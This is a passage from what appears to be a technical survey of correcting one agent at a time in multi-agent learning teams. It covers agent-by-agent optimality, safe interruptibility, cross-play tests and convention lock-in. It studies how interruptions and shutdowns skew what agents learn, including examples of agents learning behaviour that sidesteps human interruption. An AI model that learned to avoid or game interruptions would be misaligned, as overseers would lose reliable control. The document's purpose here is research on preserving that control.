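A smaller example shows where this coordination comes from. Two spiders on a line are trying to catch two stationary flies, and under the starting rule both may head for the same fly. When the first spider's turn comes, it chooses its move by taking into account what the second spider will do under the starting rule. If the second spider will reach the nearer fly first, the first spider saves time by heading for the farther one. In this example, taking turns produces the best possible plan without anyone designing the teamwork.

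Bertsekas notes that the proof still works if each turn finds some change that lowers the cost whenever there is one, so a supervisor wouldn't have to find the best change. This is much more realistic for a person, but still demanding, because the supervisor has to notice whenever an improvement is available and recognise that it is real, including its effects on later steps. The human coach in hide-and-seek had no way to check this before each click.

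The changes also have to come one after another. Bertsekas gives an example with different costs from those of the two-agent game. Here the team's cost is 0 if the agents pick different numbers, 1 if both pick 0, and 2 if both pick 1. Suppose both are picking 0. Either agent could reduce the cost to 0 by switching to 1, but if both switch at once, the cost rises to 2. If they take turns, agent 1 switches to 1, and agent 2 then does best by staying at 0.

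This is a reason for caution about Mattson and colleagues' method, in which the demonstrator teaches one agent at a time but the software then updates all the agents together. Bertsekas's guarantee doesn't cover this method, because each agent learns to act alongside teammates that are changing in the same update. Mattson and colleagues' experiments suggest that updating the agents together often does little harm, perhaps because the next round of demonstrations corrects any mismatch.

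### Where the improvement stops

If there are finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many joint policies. The procedure can't return to an earlier policy while the cost keeps falling, so the cost must eventually stop falling. Bertsekas adds a rule that an agent keeps its current action when another would be equally good, so the team doesn't switch back and forth between equally good policies. The procedure then ends at an agent-by-agent optimal policy, which no change to a single agent's policy can improve.

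The procedure may end there even when a much better joint policy exists. In the two-agent game, a team that starts with both agents picking 0 stays there, because either agent would raise the cost from 1 to 2 by switching on its turn. The cost would fall to 0 if both agents picked 1, but a supervisor correcting one agent at a time would never find a worthwhile change, however many rounds they made. They would find the better policy by comparing all four combinations.

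The order of turns can also determine the team's final result. Suppose agent 1 is picking 1 and agent 2 is picking 0, so the cost is 2. If agent 1 goes first, its best choice is to switch to 0 to match agent 2, which lowers the cost to 1. Agent 2 then has no reason to change, and the team stays there. If agent 2 goes first, it switches to 1 to match agent 1, and the cost falls to 0, the best possible result.

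Every change in both sequences was the best one available at the time, and the cost never rose. A supervisor watching the first sequence would have seen one successful correction and then no need for another. The supervisor could not have told from the record of those turns that starting with the other agent would have been better. Bertsekas allows the order to change from one round to the next, but the guarantee doesn't determine which order is best.

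Bertsekas doubts that a team will often start out stuck in this way. The starting policy in his method is usually a simple rule, such as heading for the nearest fly, which tends to leave plenty for a single agent to improve. The seekers in hide-and-seek also started with a simple rule. Agents that have already learned together are more likely to be stuck, because their training has probably removed many of the improvements that one agent could make alone. Changing several agents together may free a stuck team, but he warns that this may not come with any meaningful guarantee of success.

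If a task's cost is a smooth, bowl-shaped function with no separate dips, an agent-by-agent optimal policy, which no agent can improve alone, is also the best policy overall. Suppose agent 1 picks any number x, agent 2 picks any number y, and the cost is (x − y)² + (x − 1)². The best outcome is again that both pick 1. Starting from 0, agent 1 does best to move halfway, to 0.5, and agent 2 then matches it. On the next round they move to 0.75, then to 0.875, and so on towards 1. In the earlier two-agent game, by contrast, there are no choices between 0 and 1, so no agent can make a small move that its teammate could follow.

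At the other extreme, strict rules about how agents must fit together can make every permitted joint policy a stopping point. Bertsekas's follow-up, *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), considers constraints under which no agent may change its action unless another agent changes too. Every permitted joint policy is then agent-by-agent optimal, however bad it is. Something similar could happen to two coding agents that exchange data through a file. If an automatic check rejects any change that makes their formats differ, a supervisor who corrects one agent at a time can never move them to a better format.

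The idea is much older than AI agents. The economist Jacob Marschak published *Elements for a Theory of Teams* in 1955, and Roy Radner followed it with *Team Decision Problems* in 1962. Both works study groups of people, such as the members of a firm, who share a goal but not all their information. In team theory, a set of decision rules is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve the team's result by changing only their own rule. Team theorists have long known that such rules may still fall short of the best the team could do. Bertsekas's agents, unlike the members of these teams, all see the full situation. Nothing is hidden in the two-agent game, so more information wouldn't help a team that is stuck at 0.

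Bertsekas's guarantee also requires that the other agents not change during a turn. Suppose again that agent 1 is picking 1 and agent 2 is picking 0. The supervisor changes agent 1 to 0, expecting the cost to fall from 2 to 1. But if agent 2 is learning at the same time, it may switch to 1 because that is the best response to agent 1's previous choice. The agents have swapped numbers, and the cost is still 2. If each keeps responding to the other's previous choice, they can keep swapping indefinitely, even though every change would have been right if the other agent had not changed too.

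## The case that teammates learn from the correction itself

Bertsekas's guarantee holds only if the other agents don't change during a turn. El Mhamdi and colleagues study agents that keep learning while a person interrupts one of them. They conclude that the interruption changes what the teammates learn, even when each agent uses a learning method that interruptions would not affect if the agent were alone.

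### The car behind

In the paper's example, two self-driving cars on a narrow road earn a reward for arriving quickly and lose a little for driving too close to the car in front. Without human intervention, they learn to drive fast with a wide gap between them. When Adam brakes in the front car, he changes which following distance earns the most reward for the car behind, whose passenger, Bob, never intervenes.

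The paper gives no figures, so suppose that Bob's car earns 10 points a minute at full speed and that Adam's braking reduces this by 3 on average. Tailgating reduces it by only 1 and keeps Adam from braking. The car then earns 7 points a minute by keeping its distance and 9 by tailgating, so it learns to tailgate.

This outcome can occur without anyone intending it, but El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a malicious Adam could use the same mechanism on purpose, by braking in a pattern that teaches the following car a dangerous habit.

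The cars are a thought experiment. The paper reports no simulations, and its case rests on proofs about simple learners.

### Ignoring one's own interruptions

The proofs build on earlier work about a single agent. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay in and sort, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

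In this model, an agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best without further interruptions. A number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often the agent obeys when someone presses the interrupt button.

Q-learning has this property because its update uses the maximum value over the available actions. When the robot goes outside and a person shuts it down, the estimate for going outside still uses the value of the best action available there, carrying a box. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually followed, so repeated shutdowns lower its estimate for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from its own policy, even when the interruption forced a different one.

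Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this to any change between the action an agent selects and the action it carries out. They show that methods which simply search for the policy with the highest total reward take such changes into account. Ignoring the changes can lead an agent to make worse choices. In one small test, an agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. An agent trained with Q-learning took the whisky because it valued its later moves as if it would still control them.

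### Why this is not enough for a team

Nobody interrupts Bob's car, so a method that makes an agent ignore its own interruptions has no effect on it. The maximum in Q-learning replaces only the agent's own next action. The reward and the next situation still depend on what every agent did, so a teammate's interruption affects the estimate through both.

The single-agent definition is also hard to apply to a team. It refers to the best policy for an agent, but in a team this depends on the policies of the others, and learners in a game may never settle on an equilibrium. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define a property of each learning step instead of the final result, and call it dynamic safe interruptibility. It has two conditions. The agents must keep trying every combination of actions in every situation, however long they learn. And the chance of any particular update must not depend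 on θ:

P(new Q | all current Qs, x, a, θ) = P(new Q | all current Qs, x, a)

Here x is the situation and a is the action whose value the agent is estimating. For a joint-action learner, a is the whole team's combination of actions, while for an independent learner it is only the agent's own action.

Joint-action learners that use Q-learning meet the second condition, because a combination of actions has the same consequences whether a policy or a person chose it. Suppose that in the two-agent game a person makes agent 1 pick action 1 while agent 2 picks action 0. Both agents record a cost of 2 for that combination, which would also be correct without the interruption.

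But a joint-action learner also has to use its estimates to choose an action. Even if it knows all four costs in the two-agent game, its best choice depends on what its teammate will do. If it predicts this from the teammate's recent behaviour, a person who keeps making the teammate pick 0 will influence the prediction. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the condition should then cover everything the agent uses to choose.

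Independent learners fail the second condition even in a very simple game. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if they match and nothing if they don't. Agent 2 currently prefers 1, and a person sometimes interrupts it and makes it pick 1. When agent 1 picks 0, it gets a reward only if agent 2 also picks 0. For that to happen, agent 2 must escape interruption (probability 1 − θ), make a random exploratory move (probability ε), and happen to land on 0 (probability ½). So

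P(reward) = (ε/2)(1 − θ)

If ε is 0.1, the chance of a reward is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.025 when θ is 0.5. Agent 1 sees only its own action, so it can't tell that a person caused the difference.

The change is small because the person forces a move that agent 2 would usually have made anyway. Suppose the person makes agent 2 pick 0 instead, again with θ at 0.5. Agent 1's chance of a reward for picking 0 rises to 0.525, so 0 looks better than 1, and agent 1 learns to coordinate with the person instead of with its teammate. If the interruptions then stop and agent 2 still prefers 1, picking 0 will succeed only one time in 20.

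The proof covers a single update. It shows that interruptions affect what a teammate learns, but not how often this leaves a team worse off.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, at the end of each step, whether a person interrupted any of them. If so, they all discard that step before updating their estimates. They don't need to know which agent was interrupted. In the matching game, this leaves only steps in which agent 2 followed its own policy, so the chance of a reward for picking 0 returns to 0.05 whatever the value of θ. In the car example, Bob's car would ignore the time when Adam was braking. It would then compare 10 for keeping its distance with 9 for tailgating, and keep its distance.

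The proof requires that the decision to interrupt not depend on how the step turns out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of how discarding can go wrong otherwise. An agent chooses between two actions, one worth ½ and the other ⅓ if later rewards aren't discounted. The second action sometimes leads to a state where a person always interrupts. If the agent deletes every episode that ends up there, only the better outcomes of the second action remain in its records. That action then appears to be worth ⅔, so the agent chooses it and is interrupted more often.

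El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by discarding single steps instead of whole episodes, and by assuming that interruptions replace an action before its result is known. Many real corrections come later, such as when a developer undoes a coding agent's edit only after the tests fail. If the agents discarded every such edit, they would have no record of these failures to learn from.

Discarding interrupted steps also does not remove every effect of an interruption. Suppose two robots can carry a box through either of two corridors, and a person who interrupts them usually leaves them near the left one. The robots discard the interrupted step but continue learning from that position, so they get more practice in the left corridor and may settle on using it, even if every update is correct. El Mhamdi and colleagues concede that interruptions can favour one equilibrium over another by making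 the agents visit some situations more often.

The need to keep exploring creates another difficulty. If a person always brakes on ice, the car will never find out what else it could do there. The agents must therefore sometimes carry on despite an interruption, though less and less often as they learn. One schedule that meets the exploration condition is

θ = 1 − c/n^(1/m)

where n is the number of visits to a situation, m is the number of agents, and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c at 1, each agent in a team of two would ignore one interruption in 1,000 after a million visits. In a team of ten, it would still ignore about one in four. El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the schedule for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect faster schedules to work in practice. Even so, few passengers would accept a brake that a car is free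 to ignore.

If agents learn by trial and reward and discard every interrupted step, a supervisor who is always intervening on one of them would leave the team almost nothing to learn from. In Mattson and colleagues' turn-taking method, the demonstrator controls one agent throughout each episode, so teammates learning this way would have to discard the whole episode. With the schedule above, they could keep only the steps in which the supervised agent ignored the interruption, and these become rarer over time. Moving to another agent wouldn't help, because every agent discards a step when any agent is interrupted, so the supervisor would have to leave the whole team alone some of the time.

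Some evidence from single robots suggests that less frequent guidance may help learning. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that when a robot was in a very uncertain situation, letting it explore within safety limits often worked better than frequent human guidance. The researchers guided the robot fully for the first three to five episodes, then demonstrated the complete task again if it failed five times in a row.

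### When a team should learn from a correction

Liu and colleagues want the agent they guide to keep its extra goal and its teammates to learn from its new behaviour. If the teammates discarded every step in which the guidance affected that agent, they could not learn to coordinate with it. Discarding those steps can also keep a team in a bad convention, because they may be the only ones that show a better alternative. Ignoring interruptions does make sense if they are temporary and the team should eventually work as if they had never happened.

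A team may also need practice at working around an interruption. *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studied teams in which some members stopped working properly. The agents learned through QMIX, a method that trains their neural networks together and then lets each agent act on what it can observe. In one task, two agents had to touch two buttons on a grid. When one agent froze, its teammate touched its own button and then wandered, because it had only learned to do half the job. An agent trained with occasional crashes touched both buttons.

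Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in battles from the video game StarCraft II. Crashed agents made random moves, and each agent had a 10% chance of crashing during testing. Training with crashes, at a rate the software adjusted to the team's performance, raised the share of battles won from 56.9% to 79.2% on one map. On another, the increase from 68.6% to 71.3% was well within the variation between runs. A fixed crash rate of 1% during training lowered the win rate on two of the four maps. Some experience of interruptions can therefore help a team, but the amount matters. A human takeover differs from a crash because the person is usually trying to do something useful.

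Similarly, if Bob's car discards every step in which Adam brakes, it loses experience of what to do when the car in front slows suddenly. It might still learn this from ordinary braking by Adam's car, but only if that happens often enough.

Even Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions that an agent should take into account. A robot that stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, or has advance notice of a stop, should plan its work so that the stop does little damage. They leave this problem open and suggest that it may need a completely different solution. A supervisor with a fixed rotation schedule creates such interruptions, since the agents could learn when each turn will come.

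Much current work on robots trains them on human interventions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method for several robots that share one policy. The software marks whether a person or the policy chose each action, much like the signal that El Mhamdi and colleagues call for, but uses only the human's actions as examples to copy. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a method that counts the start of an intervention as a negative reward. This may suit a robot that works alone, but it could make matters worse with the two cars. If Bob's car received a penalty whenever Adam braked, it would have even more reason to tailgate.

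Human corrections are also not always improvements. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it learned. The person's action had a higher estimated future reward than the action the robot would have taken in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. *Q-OIL* concludes that a robot should treat corrections as soft guidance, a compromise between copying them all and discarding them all.

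### Neural networks and other remedies

The proofs of El Mhamdi and colleagues cover agents that store a separate estimate for each situation and action. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so an update for one can change its estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that such a network may fit too closely to the situations that interruptions lead to. They suggest changing experience replay, in which a network learns from a store of past steps, so that it more often uses steps from periods when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time. No one seems to have published a test of this idea in a team.

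More recent experiments have paused one member of a team after training. *MAWAM* (2026) reports a test in which robot arms pass an object along a line and the researchers hold one arm back. The jointly trained team succeeded in 95 of 100 runs without the pause and 99 with it. Successes for independent agents rose from 39 to 44. The pause evidently did no harm, but the policies were fixed, so the arms could not learn a bad habit from it.

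Another approach is to keep the experience but adjust the agent's reward to cancel the effect of the interruption. Stuart Armstrong's *Indifference* (2019) describes two self-driving cars training for a race. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and adjust its reward so that it neither gains nor loses from the interruption. Each car is then indifferent to its own interruptions, but it can still win by forcing its rival onto the ice. The cars are competitors, but the method has the same gap in a cooperative team because it deals only with an agent's own interruptions.

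Armstrong's solution is to correct every agent's reward whenever a person interrupts any of them. Suppose two evenly matched cars are racing, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −1. If a person brakes one car, the other's expected reward rises from 0 to 1, so the other car receives a correction of −1 and gains nothing by causing the interruption. The agents could still learn from the interrupted steps, which would help a team whose supervisor is nearly always intervening.

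The calculation is much harder than signaling that someone has intervened, because each agent has to estimate the reward it would have received without the interruption, which depends on what all the others would have done. In the comments on *Indifference*, Davidmanheim objects that designers would need to know a great deal about every agent, and that a new agent joining the group could disrupt the balance. A developer adds a new agent in this way by opening another coding session halfway through a task.

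## How closely teammates adapt to one another

The case for correcting one agent at a time depends on how closely the agents have adapted to one another. Liu and colleagues count on the other agents to adjust to the one that a human guides, and Ji and colleagues expect improving one agent to improve the team. But if agents have learned to rely on one another's exact behavior, changing one of them could make the team worse, even if the change looks like an improvement.

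### How the fit develops

In the two-agent game, an agent's best choice depends on q, the fraction of the time its teammate picks 1. Picking 0 gives a loss of 1 if the teammate picks 0 and 2 if it picks 1, so the average loss is 1 + q. Picking 1 gives a loss of 2 if the teammate picks 0 and none if it picks 1, so the average loss is 2(1 − q). The two averages are equal when q is one third.

Suppose the teammate starts with q at 0.2 and later learns to use 0.5. At first, the average penalty is 1.2 for picking 0 and 1.6 for picking 1. Later, it is 1.5 for picking 0 and 1 for picking 1. An independent learner that still relies on its early experience will make the wrong choice, although its estimates were accurate at the time. This is a simple case of non-stationarity: more experience improves a learner's estimates in a fixed environment, but here the older experience makes them worse.

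In co-adaptation, the agents' policies come to fit one another. If both agents pick 1 more than a third of the time, each has a reason to pick it more often, and they end up always picking it. If both pick it less often, they end up never picking it. Either way, the non-stationarity fades because neither agent has a reason to keep changing, but each agent's policy works only with a partner that makes the same choice.

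### Swapping partners

Researchers measure this dependence with a test called cross-play. They train several teams separately, swap members between them, and record the scores without letting anyone learn further. They compare the result with self-play, the score of agents that trained together. For two teams, A and B, with two agents each,

cross-play = ½ [score(A₁, B₂) + score(B₁, A₂)]

If one pair in the two-agent game has settled on 0 and another on 1, the first pair has a cost of 1 and the second has a cost of 0. If the pairs swap partners, either new pair has a cost of 2.

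*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that Hanabi agents trained with a leading method of the time scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own partners but 2.52 with partners from other training runs. One agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as a request to play the second card.

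Their remedy, other-play, shuffles the names of the colours separately for each agent during training, so that a code based on a particular colour stops working. Other-play and an extra task, predicting which cards were playable, together raised the cross-play score to 22.07, while self-play stayed at 24.06. The extra task alone gave a cross-play score of 17.65. The score of 2.52 is an extreme case, partly because those agents also differed in network design. A published self-play agent, picked by the researchers for its cross-play, still scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in their random seed. But 20 members of a board game club averaged only 9.15 with that agent, compared with 15.75 with an other-play agent.

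A three-player version is closer to a supervised team, because two matching players can stay while the third comes from elsewhere. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with partners from the same run and 17.36 with partners from different runs. Off-belief learning, which limits what agents infer from one another's past moves, scored 20.52 and 20.41 in its simplest form. Those agents scored almost the same after a swap, but over three points lower than the other-play agents when teams stayed together.

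In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied the same problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. Agents that had trained together developed narrow habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while a human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they expected everyone to walk in the same direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a study with 60 participants, agents trained with a model of human play scored significantly higher than those trained only with other agents.

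Carroll and colleagues plotted their scores but did not list them. The figures below come from *OvercookedV2*, for which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten new pairs in each of the same five kitchens. The last two columns are for a second set of pairs, which started each training episode in a different situation.

| Kitchen | Own partner | Swapped partner | Own partner, varied starts | Swapped partner, varied starts |
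|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The dependence varies widely with the task. Swapping partners did not lower the score in two of the kitchens, probably because there are few good ways to work in them, but it lowered the score by almost two thirds in Counter Circuit.

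Gessler and colleagues took the varied starting situations from games between mixed pairs, but each agent still trained only with its own partner, so the pairs could not agree on a shared convention. Yet the gap nearly vanished in Forced Coordination and shrank by more than half in Counter Circuit. Much of the original loss must therefore have come from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting plans. For example, an agent that knows how to make soup may still stand idle because someone has left plates on several counters.

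A supervisor would need to tell these problems apart. If correcting one agent puts its teammate in an unfamiliar situation, the teammate needs practice in more situations. That practice won't help if the correction conflicts with the teammate's convention, because one of the two agents has to change what it does.

### Cross-play in 2025 and 2026

Cross-play between training runs is still the standard test. It usually varies only the random seed, so it might miss problems between agents built by different people. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using 11 versions of other-play in Yokai, a cooperative card game. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another. The researchers had already dropped 11 more versions that did badly even with their own partners, and they tested only one method in one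 game.

Newer training methods have made the gap much smaller. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary independent learners a large bonus for keeping their actions random during training. The bonus discourages an agent from committing early to an arbitrary habit. After training, the agents always took their most likely action. This produced nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make every training run reach the same policy also made that policy extremely poor.

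They use a small game to show why compatibility with new teammates can lower a team's score. A pair earns 2 if both agents choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses each. If either agent chooses a third action, the pair earns 1. Teams that always stay together should settle on one of the first two actions. But if half the teams settle on each, randomly mixed pairs earn 0 on average, so agents that will meet strangers do better with the third. By the same reasoning, a team that expects corrections might do well to accept a slightly lower score in return for habits that depend less on a particular teammate.

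In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote policies as computer programs. The models could test each program only with its own partner, but were told that it would later have to work with unfamiliar ones. The programs played OvercookedV2, a harder version of the cooking game Overcooked that hides some information from each cook. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with swapped ones. Programs by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 and 137, and programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 134 in both cases. Coding agents scored highest with swapped partners in all six kitchens tested.

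Some dependence remained where the cooks had to form a convention during the game. In the larger kitchen of this kind, the score of GPT-6 Astra's programs fell from 214 to 177 after a swap. Chirra and colleagues also point out that good cross-play within one method is necessary but not sufficient for working with strangers. Coding agents halfway through a shared project also differ from these programs in that nobody has told them to write code that would suit an unknown partner.

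### What a swap shows about a correction

A partner swap resembles a very large correction that replaces one agent's entire policy. Even an excellent replacement may fail with new teammates. The Hanabi agents that scored 2.52 together had each scored about 24 in their own teams, so a supervisor who tested one there would have approved it. The only reliable way to test a correction is to try it with the agent's actual teammates.

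Swaps probably overstate the harm that ordinary corrections do, because a short takeover or a new instruction leaves most of an agent's policy unchanged, and teammates have no time to learn in cross-play. Some changes also help immediately. In the simulated hide-and-seek games, replacing one of three uncoached seekers with a coached one that had a better network made the team considerably more successful. The seekers could see where their teammates were and did not use a code of hints that the newcomer could misread.

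A team's score can also hold steady after a correction without the teammates having adjusted to it, because one of them may be doing more of the work. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) argue in *Who is Helping Whom?* that a team may score well because a person does the work of an agent that doesn't adapt. In most kitchens in the game Overcooked, one cook can make the soup alone, so they counted the times when one player's action made the other's next step possible and contributed to a finished soup, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. Agents with high scores often failed to respond to partners who offered this kind of help.

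### One-sided compromise between language models

Language models can respond to a partner without further training, so they might seem better able to adjust to a correction. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured how pairs of agents adjusted to each other from round to round. Every agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024, and a sentence or two in its prompt made it cautious, neutral or bold. Each agent chose among nine locations. It earned L² points for choosing location L, but higher-numbered locations carried a greater risk of a predator attack, in which it lost 10 points.

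The agents first learned the risks in 120 rounds alone, then played 60 rounds with a partner. Each pair went to the midpoint of the two partners' choices, and each agent then saw what the other had chosen. The researchers compared 800 agents, in 400 pairs, with 764 people who had done the same task.

On average, the two agents in a pair moved towards each other, as people did. The more cautious agent moved by about 0.67 of a location and the bolder one by 0.36. Among people, the bolder member moved more, by 0.54 compared with 0.34 for the cautious one.

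Agents adjusted much less than people from one round to the next. After a successful round, people closed about 37% of the distance to their partner with their next choice, and agents closed about 8%. People also returned concessions, moving about 0.15 of a location towards a partner who had just moved one location towards them. Agents moved 0.016 of a location, too little to distinguish from zero. Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's preference, on a scale where 1 means following it completely. The average was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents.

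Nobody corrected an agent during the experiment, but the rates above give a rough idea of what might happen if a supervisor did. Suppose two agents both favour location 7, and the supervisor moves one to location 3 and keeps it there. In the next round, the other agent would move about 0.3 locations towards it, compared with about 1.5 for a human teammate, so the correction would have little effect on the second agent for a while.

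A corrected agent may adapt to its teammate unless the supervisor keeps its behavior fixed. The sentence that made an agent cautious was much like an instruction a supervisor might type. When a cautious agent worked with a bold one, the pair's average choice rose from 5.2 alone to 5.7 together, because the cautious agent moved toward its partner more than the partner moved toward it. Bolder choices also tended to earn more points in this game, which gave the cautious agents a good reason to change.

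A teammate can cancel a correction. The pair goes to the midpoint of its two choices, so if one partner moves from location 5 to 3, an agent that wants to stay at 5 can choose 7. In the fitted model, about 25% of agents tended to move away from their partner in this way, compared with 18% of people.

The study tested only one model, and its fixed attitudes to risk may have made the agents more rigid. The agents also couldn't message each other. In a team whose members can talk, the corrected agent could explain why it had changed, and the others might adjust faster.

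### Training with varied partners

Agents depend less on particular teammates if they have practised with many. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 Overcooked agents separately and saved copies of each as a beginner, a half-trained player and an expert. They then trained a new agent with all of these copies, whose policies stayed fixed, so only the new agent adapted. Paired with a model of human play, it made 10.6 deliveries per game, while an agent trained only with the experts made 4.7. The weaker partners seem to have helped by creating situations that experts rarely get into, as the clumsy teammates did in Mattson and colleagues' experiments.

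Training with varied partners doesn't always help. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents together in Hanabi and did not get good cross-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where self-play agents' scores fell from 154 to −55 in cross-play, the scores of agents trained by Strouse and colleagues' method fell only from 64 to 46. These agents depended less on who their partner was, but their scores were fairly low with any partner.

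Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the surroundings in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In their simplest task, two agents had to meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents that had trained with many goal positions, but only with copies of themselves, coped well with new positions. But when the partner was also new, they scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. The higher-scoring agents had also learned to predict what would happen next, including their partner's moves, so the varied partners may not account for the whole difference.

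The method also scored significantly higher than five others in Overcooked games with 73 people, who rated its agents as the most adaptable. The agents adjusted to their partner's skill. An agent with a well-trained partner put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add another, but if the partner was poorly trained, the agent walked to a pot that needed only one more onion so that at least one soup would start cooking.

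An agent with this training might treat a corrected teammate as another unfamiliar partner. But a supervisor may change a teammate's policy halfway through a task, and the agent never trained with partners whose policies changed.

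## Whether one corrected agent can undo an early convention

Agents that have adapted to one another, like the pair that stays at 0 in the two-agent game, have a reason to keep even poor habits. In this situation, called lock-in, an early convention persists because no agent gains by being the only one to abandon it. Whether a supervisor can undo the convention by correcting one agent depends mostly on how the other agents learn and how many there are.

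### How learners settle on the safe choice

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies pairs of Q-learners in small games where both agents receive the same payoff. In one of these, the climbing game, agent A picks a column of the payoff table and agent B picks a row.

| | A picks a0 | A picks a1 | A picks a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B picks b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
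| **B picks b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **B picks b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome, 11, requires a0 and b0 together. But early in learning both agents choose almost at random, so A's estimate for each action is close to the average of its column:

a0: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.3
a1: (−30 + 7 + 0) / 3 = −7.7
a2: (0 + 6 + 5) / 3 = 3.7

B's averages are −6.3 for b0, −5.7 for b1 and 1.7 for b2. Both agents therefore start with their third action, and the team earns 5. Researchers call this relative overgeneralization. An action that does acceptably with every partner action looks better than one that does very well with one and badly with another.

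The pair then improves a little. While A keeps picking a2, B discovers that b1 yields 6 instead of 5. Once B switches to b1, A discovers that a1 yields 7 instead of 6. The improvement stops there, because any change by one agent alone lowers the payoff to 6, 0 or −30.

Claus and Boutilier argue that both independent learners and joint-action learners will almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one, if they keep trying every action but explore less over time. To leave an equilibrium, the agents usually need to make many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less likely as they explore less. A convention therefore gets harder to undo as it ages, even if nothing else changes.

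The size of the penalty for a mismatch also matters. In another of their games, the team earns 10 in either of two good combinations, 2 in a safe one, and a penalty k if the agents aim for different good combinations. Against a partner who acts at random, aiming for either good combination averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action has the higher average once k is below −8. With a penalty of −100, the pair is virtually certain to end up in the safe combination and earn 2.

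Joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners in a simple coordination game, because they still weight the value of each combination of actions by how often their partner has chosen its part. Claus and Boutilier had more success when agents gave extra weight to the best result an action could bring. In a preliminary test with a penalty of −10, two versions of this method led to the best outcome every time. Claus and Boutilier also point out that an agent could deliberately repeat an action that pays badly now until its partner changes its choice. A supervisor can have the same effect by making one agent repeat an action.

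### How long to hold one agent

The two-agent game shows what such a hold would require. The figures here are hand calculations for this example, not published experimental results. Both agents are independent learners that have settled on action 0, so each estimates a penalty of 1 for action 0 and 2 for action 1. They have a learning rate of 0.1 and choose at random one time in ten, so they try the less attractive action about once in 20 steps. The supervisor now makes agent 1 pick action 1 every time.

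Agent 2 keeps picking 0 at first, which now costs 2. After n such steps, its estimate for 0 is

2 − 0.9ⁿ

Agent 2's estimate for 0 approaches 2 but never passes it, so agent 2 can't switch until it has tried 1. One trial incurs no penalty and lowers its estimate for 1 from 2 to 1.8. Agent 2 then prefers 1 as soon as its estimate for 0 is above 1.8, which takes 16 plays of 0. In a typical run it switches at step 17, but the average is about 25 steps because in some runs it doesn't try 1 for a long time.

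The supervisor can't release agent 1 yet. Most of agent 1's forced moves went badly, so it still estimates a cost of nearly 2 for picking 1, compared with 1 for picking 0. If the supervisor releases it at step 17, it goes back to picking 0. The next round costs 2, agent 2's estimate for 1 rises to 1.82, and agent 2 also goes back to 0, which undoes the correction. If the supervisor keeps holding agent 1 instead, agent 2 keeps picking 1, and each step lowers agent 1's estimate for 1 by 10%. That estimate falls below 1 after about seven more steps, so a hold of about 24 steps is enough in a typical run.

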